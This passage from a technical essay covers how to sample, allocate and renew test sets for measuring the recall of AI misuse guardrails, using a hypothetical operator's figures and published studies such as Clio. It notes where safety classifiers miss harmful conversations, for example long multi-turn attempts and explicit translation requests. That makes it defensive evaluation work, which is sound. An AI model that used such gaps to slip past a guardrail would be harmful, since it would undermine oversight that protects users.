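The groups are strata, and for misuse they could combine the type of harm, the form of the request, its language and length, and the number of turns. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sorts harmful conversations into 15 categories. Combining those with four forms, six languages, three lengths, and single or multiple turns gives 15 × 4 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 2,160 strata. With 200 examples, more than 90% of the strata would be empty. Even the month's 20,000 attempts at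 misuse would average only about nine per stratum.

Each new dimension multiplies the number of cells in the grid, and some dimensions, such as writing style, are hard to leave out. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, had a language model rewrite test questions in the style of 1,200 invented people while keeping the content. Some styles consistently lowered the scores of all the models they tested. The questions covered reading, reasoning and coding, not guardrails, but guardrails also depend heavily on style. Adding five writing styles would raise the grid to 10,800 cells.

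*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) generates tests for language models from such a grid. Its sampler guarantees each cell at least N/|S| items, rounded down, where N is the total number of items and |S| the number of cells. With 200 examples and 2,160 cells, that guarantee is zero. The sampler also balances each dimension separately, which is possible even with 200 examples. Each of the 15 harms would get about 13 examples and each of the six languages about 33. But a set balanced this way could easily contain no example of role play in Spanish, which a guardrail may miss even if it handles role play in English and plain requests in Spanish.

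Each attempt must also belong to only one stratum, but harm categories often overlap. In Mo and colleagues' collection, 35% of the unsafe cases belong to more than one category. An operator therefore needs a rule for assigning these cases, such as counting each attempt under its most serious harm.

A practical design merges cells until each stratum can have enough examples. Defining the strata by features that a computer can read lets the operator sample conversations from each stratum before anyone knows which ones are misuse. Suppose the invented operator has improved its guardrail somewhat and now uses three strata. "Short" means up to ten turns.

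| Stratum | Share of misuse | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversations in English | 70% | 95% |
| Short conversations in other languages | 25% | 60% |
| Long conversations in any language | 5% | 30% |

Overall recall is 0.70 × 95% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.05 × 30% = 83%.

### Dividing 200 test examples

Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the examples equal to its share of the misuse, so the operator would test 140, 50 and 10 attempts. The method is easy to explain, and every example counts equally in the result.

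Neyman allocation also takes account of how much the results vary within a stratum. If a guardrail catches nearly everything in a stratum, a few examples are enough to establish that. If it catches about half, the result of a small test depends much more on luck. Let W be a stratum's share of misuse, p the guardrail's recall there, and S = √(p(1 − p)) the standard deviation of the results. The number of examples for the stratum is then

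n × (W × S)/Σ(W × S)

where n is the total number and the sum runs over all strata.

| Stratum | W | S | W × S | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, English | 0.70 | 0.218 | 0.153 | 102 |
| Short, other languages | 0.25 | 0.490 | 0.122 | 82 |
| Long | 0.05 | 0.458 | 0.023 | 15 |

Rounding leaves one example unassigned. Compared with proportional allocation, the first stratum loses 38 examples and the second gains 32. Neyman published the rule in 1934, but Alexander Chuprov had found it in 1923, according to *Stratified Sampling*, a university lecture on survey methods. When costs differ between strata, the lecture divides each W × S by the square root of the cost per example. If long conversations took four times as long to check as other examples, the W × S for their stratum would count half as much.

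With 200 examples, the standard error of this guardrail's overall recall is 2.7 percentage points if they are drawn at random from all misuse, 2.3 with proportional allocation, and 2.1 with Neyman allocation. Matching the precision of Neyman allocation would take about 234 examples allocated proportionally or 318 drawn at random.

So most of the improvement comes from using strata at all. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* also reports only small gains over proportional allocation on one set of human preference ratings. Allocating by predicted spread cut the squared error by 3% with one model's scores and 7% with another's.

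The main difficulty with Neyman allocation is that it requires an estimate of recall in each stratum, which is what the test is supposed to measure. If the staff wrongly believed that recall was 99% on short conversations in other languages, they would test only about 25 attempts there, and the standard error would be 2.8 points, slightly larger than with no strata. *Stratified Sampling* therefore recommends the method only to people who are confident in their estimates of spread.

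Wrongly assuming that recall in a stratum is near 100% does the most damage, because S falls quickly there but changes little between recalls of 20% and 80%. An operator that has never tested a stratum can assume S = 0.5, the highest possible value. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar precaution. The method estimates the spread from how consistently a smaller model answers the same question ten times, then adds 0.75 to every estimate. A stratum that appears to have no variation still gets at least 60% as many labels per item as the most varied one. With 70 labels, the method reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling.

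Another solution is to update the estimates during the test, as the algorithm in *TS-Neyman* (2026) does. A simpler one is to choose numbers between those given by proportional and Neyman allocation. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, from Statistics Canada's survey journal, proves that precision hardly changes near the best compromise. Halfway between the two rules, the invented operator would test about 121, 66 and 13 attempts, and the standard error would still be about 2.1 points.

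### Adding harm to the allocation

Neyman allocation gives long conversations only 15 examples because they are a small share of misuse. But people planning serious operations may work over many turns. If an average attempt in a long conversation would do ten times as much harm as one in a short conversation, recall weighted by harm is only 67%.

To estimate recall by harm as precisely as possible, the operator multiplies each stratum's W × S by its harm weight w. The table compares this rule with the others and gives both standard errors in percentage points.

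| Rule | Short, English | Short, other languages | Long | Error in recall by count | Error in recall by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 140 | 50 | 10 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Neyman | 102 | 82 | 15 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Neyman with harm weights | 60 | 49 | 91 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Equal | 67 | 67 | 66 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Weighting by harm moves 76 examples into long conversations and makes the estimate of ordinary recall only slightly worse. Equal allocation does about as well on harm and better on ordinary recall, and it requires no guesses about either. With only a few strata, it is probably the best choice for an operator that cares about both harm and ordinary recall.

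Large weights can distort the test. If an attempt in a long conversation counted 100 times as much, the rule would assign 179 of the 200 examples to that stratum, and the error in ordinary recall would rise to 5.9 points. Such weights need a good justification, which existing tests rarely provide. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

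All these rules determine how many examples to take from a stratum, and the calculations assume the examples are drawn at random from the real attempts in it. At a base rate of 0.2%, reviewers would have to search about 100,000 conversations to find 200 attempts. The staff could instead write 67 long conversations in a few days, but the guardrail's recall on those might be far from 30%.

More examples would not correct that error, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also argues. It compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from a public chat log. By one measure, prompts within these sets had a similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the logged queries. Most logged queries are harmless, though, so the sets could be unlike ordinary use and still resemble real attacks.

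### Correcting the mix afterwards

An operator that learns an attempt's stratum only after drawing it can still use post-stratification. It calculates recall separately in each stratum, then averages the results, weighting each stratum by its real share of misuse.

Suppose a random sample of 200 attempts happens to include 150 short ones in English, 44 short ones in other languages and 6 long ones. The guardrail catches 141, 27 and 2 of them, or 85% of the total. The sample has too many of the easy English attempts. Post-stratification gives

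0.70 × 141/150 + 0.25 × 27/44 + 0.05 × 2/6 = 82.8%

which is much closer to the true 83%.

Truong and colleagues used the same method because some of their rewritten questions had lost information, and discarding those changed the mix of easy and hard questions. They sorted the original questions into ten groups by difficulty and reweighted the results to restore the original mix.

The shares are estimates. If the operator takes them from a separate audit of 200 random attempts, the standard error with Neyman allocation rises from 2.1 to 2.5 points. Rough shares are still much better than none. Yu and colleagues cite a test in which Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. They multiplied each failure rate by how common such requests are in WildChat and got about 11 failures per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hate, a much larger relative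 difference than between the failure rates alone. This calculation assumes the test's prompts are as hard to refuse as real requests in the same category.

Post-stratification is unreliable when a stratum has almost no examples. It requires at least one example in each stratum, and estimating the margin of error requires at least two, because variation can't be measured from a single result. A useful estimate of recall within a stratum requires far more. If the guardrail caught 5 of 15 long attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on them would run from about 15% to 58%. In the worst case, when recall is about 50%, a margin of 20 points either way takes 24 examples, and a margin of 10 points takes 96. A set of 200 test examples is therefore enough for about eight strata with the wider margin, but only two with the narrower one.

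### Examples for training

Measuring a guardrail and improving it often require different examples. Neyman allocation puts half of the test examples into short English conversations, where the guardrail already catches 95% of misuse attempts. Each month the guardrail misses about 700 attempts there, 2,000 in short conversations in other languages, and 700 in long conversations. New seeds should go where they are likely to prevent the most harm, which depends on how many attempts a stratum contains, how harmful those attempts are, and how much recall is likely to rise.

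Suppose a batch of new seeds could improve recall in only one of three strata. In the first, recall would rise from 95% to 97% and the guardrail would catch 280 more attempts. In the second, it would rise from 60% to 80%, catching 1,000 more. In the third, it would rise from 30% to 80%, catching 500 more. The second stratum is the best choice by count, but the third is better if attempts in long conversations are ten times as harmful.

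A developer can also choose training examples by how the current guardrail handles each one. *DT-Guard* (2026) runs the model three times on each example. It skips the examples the model always gets right and uses written reasoning to teach the model the ones it always gets wrong. When the answers are mixed, it trains the model to prefer its correct answers to its wrong ones.

Knowing which kind of error a guardrail makes also helps in choosing examples. Before Sangfor added examples of gambling, its guardrail caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests. On role play, it caught 97% of harmful requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Sangfor therefore keeps a larger share of the easy examples on whichever side, harmful or harmless, the guardrail already handles better. After training with this mix, the guardrail caught 98% of harmful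 role-play requests, compared with 89% after training on only the difficult examples. Training only on past failures can evidently make a guardrail worse at cases it would otherwise get right.

Examples chosen this way are useless for estimating recall, because they include too many of the guardrail's failures.

### Searching traffic for missing strata

No allocation rule assigns examples to a stratum that nobody has defined. To look for new types of harm, Sangfor compares the meaning of incoming conversations with the guardrail's training data. A model turns each text into an embedding. For a conversation x, the novelty score is

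s(x) = (1/10) × Σ [1 − cos(x, x′)]

where the sum runs over the ten training examples x′ most similar to x, and cos is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. If those ten have an average similarity of 0.85, the score is 0.15.

Sangfor scores each training example against all the others and counts a conversation as novel if its score is higher than 99% of those scores. It recalculates this threshold whenever it updates the training data, so a harm that the guardrail has learned no longer counts as novel.

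The threshold is set so that about 1% of conversations that resemble the training data would still exceed it, which on the hypothetical service would be up to 100,000 a month. Sangfor therefore groups the conversations flagged as novel into clusters and sends a cluster to its staff only if it contains at least 30 conversations. The staff then decide whether the cluster reflects a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

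The minimum cluster size limits what the method can find. An earlier estimate was that 2,400 of the invented service's monthly attempts were of unfamiliar kinds. Many of those kinds could form large enough clusters if there were 29 of them with about 83 attempts each, but none would if each of the 2,400 attempts were a different kind.

The method also requires a large training set. Sangfor's original guardrail had about 200,000 training records. The invented operator's first 40 seeds included only eight for each kind of misuse, so the ten nearest neighbours of any fraud attempt would include at least two seeds about something else. Nearly all ordinary traffic would look novel compared with those 40 examples.

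Even with plenty of data, novelty is an imperfect sign of harm. *TIDIER* (2026), which describes a system for detecting hateful requests to image generators, warns that the system's novelty search misses some new harms because they are close to known concepts. Clustering can also split one concept into several small groups, which would be a particular problem with a minimum cluster size of 30.

Detectors that look for unusual wording have an even larger gap, because they miss new harms written in ordinary language, as AdaptiveGuard's results showed. Its detector marked only 20% to 60% of the examples as unusual even for the four threats it did detect. Sangfor's score may do better because it compares meaning, but a question about hot pot that places Chongqing in South Korea could still look much like harmless questions about food.

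### How Clio groups conversations

Another way to find missing strata is to group all of a service's conversations, whether or not they look new, and compare the groups with what the guardrail flags. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses for this. Claude first extracts facts from each conversation, such as its topic and language. The tool turns the topic descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones with k-means, a method that sorts points around a chosen number of centres. Claude then writes a title and summary for each cluster and arranges the clusters into broader categories.

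Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics to the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a month of the invented service's traffic would cost around $4,900. According to an update to the announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the tool is now called Anthropic Insights.

To check its safety classifiers, Anthropic had Claude rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often missed requests to translate sexually explicit content. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an extremely violent and sexual novel, and 31% in one about unrestricted role play on sensitive themes.

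An operator can use these percentages to decide where to look, but they don't measure recall, because some conversations in such clusters may be acceptable. The invented operator could make translation a new stratum, have people read a random sample of its conversations, and measure recall there.

Clustering can also find misuse that is invisible in any one conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts generating search-engine spam, although no individual conversation broke its rules.

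Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't find rare behaviour or prove that something is absent. On the invented service, a random million conversations would contain about 2,000 attempts at misuse. A type of misuse that made up 1% of these attempts would appear in only 20 conversations, which Clio could easily group into a larger, harmless cluster. The comparison also treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it would not reveal a harm that both Claude and the classifiers miss. Random audits of unflagged traffic are still necessary.

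### Harmless examples that resemble misuse

The same comparison identifies harmless conversations that the classifiers flag. At Anthropic, these included job seekers asking for help with their résumés, programmers asking about network security, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A guardrail team might never have thought of the last one.

Such cases make good harmless near-matches for training. The share of harmless examples that are near-matches should depend on what the guardrail is learning. Sangfor uses 20% to 30% when it adds a new disguise and 100% when it adds a new harm.

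A test should treat near-matches as a separate stratum. The invented guardrail raises about 14,300 false alarms a month, a false positive rate of 0.14%. Suppose near-matches are 1% of harmless traffic and the guardrail wrongly flags 5% of them. A test with equal numbers of near-matches and ordinary harmless conversations would give a false positive rate of about 2.5%, roughly 18 times the real one. An operator who believed that figure might raise the threshold unnecessarily and let more misuse through.

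### Renewing the set without spoiling the test

A seed set goes out of date as offenders change their methods, but replacing it completely would make the guardrail worse at catching older threats. Sangfor keeps the selected examples from every earlier round and adds new ones. It releases an updated guardrail only if F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. If F1 on the new threat is below 90, Sangfor generates new examples. Otherwise, it trains the guardrail further.

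The test set needs new examples too. One reasonable plan is to replace 50 of the 200 test attempts each month with new random draws, which renews the whole set every four months. Recall on the 50 new attempts also gives a rough warning if the guardrail is getting worse. The standard error of that recall is almost five percentage points, so chance could explain a drop of several points. To compare two versions of the guardrail, the operator should run both on the same current set.

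Once a team trains a guardrail on test attempts it missed, or adjusts the threshold to catch them, those attempts no longer measure how the guardrail handles unfamiliar misuse. The team should remove them from the test set before using them this way, along with close variants and translations. It should also retire a random selection of the attempts that the guardrail caught, because removing only the failures would raise measured recall without improving the guardrail.

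Fomin's tests showed that keeping the prompts for building and testing separate is not enough if they all come from the same source. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which describes a safety patch for language models, acknowledges this limit in its own results, because the prompts for building and testing the patch came from the same benchmarks.

A guardrail can score much lower on cases from sources it wasn't trained on. Mo and colleagues trained guardrails on seven datasets and kept two others for testing. One Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 91.4 on unseen cases from the seven training datasets and 46.4 on the other two. LlamaGuard's F1 fell from 90.5 to 66.1. Part of the drop may come from a different mix of harmful and harmless cases. A team with few sources can at least hold out all the prompts by one writer, or from one later month, for testing.

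### A short coverage report

Pollsters already have rules for telling readers whom a sample leaves out. *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), requires a description of the sampling frame and of any part of the target population that the design does not cover. AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Update* adds that members must estimate the size of that part if possible. Its example is an address list that covers only 97% of adults because it omits post office boxes and newly built homes.

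Safety tests often lack even the description. In a review of 210 tests, Yu and colleagues found that only 72 (34%) stated which risks they did not cover. CoEval lists how many examples each stratum received, which is a good start, but it can include only strata that someone has defined. A report should also make clear whether its recall figure applies only to the test examples or to a wider population. Guidance on AI evaluations from NIST, the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and a second measure of performance.

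A guardrail team can fit the essential information on one page. For the invented service, it might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | All attempts at misuse on the service in September 2026, counted by conversation |
| Frame | Conversations that the operator may review, about 80% of traffic |
| Seeds | 80 examples that six staff members wrote or collected by 31 August |
| Test data | 200 real attempts from September, drawn at random within each stratum and separate from the training and threshold data |
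| Known omissions | Users who opted out and business customers, about 20% of traffic; kinds of misuse absent from the last audit, about 12% of attempts (6% to 18%) |
| Guardrail | Version 4, threshold 0.40, false positive rate 0.14% |
| Next renewal | 31 October, or after any change to the guardrail |

A second table gives the results by stratum, with 95% confidence intervals. The operator chose equal allocation and took the shares of misuse from an earlier random audit of 200 attempts.

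| Stratum | Share of misuse | Seeds | Test attempts | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, English | 70% | 40 | 67 | 64 | 96% (88% to 98%) |
| Short, other languages | 25% | 25 | 67 | 40 | 60% (48% to 71%) |
| Long | 5% | 15 | 66 | 20 | 30% (21% to 42%) |
| All, weighted by share | 100% | 80 | 200 | 124 | 83% (78% to 89%) |

The guardrail caught 124 of the 200 test attempts, or 62%, but that figure understates recall for the service because the test deliberately includes so many long conversations. The weighted figure of 83% applies only to conversations in the frame. If a fifth of all misuse occurs in conversations that nobody is allowed to review, and the operator assumes nothing about recall in those conversations, recall for the whole service could be anywhere from about 67% to 87%, even before allowing for sampling error.
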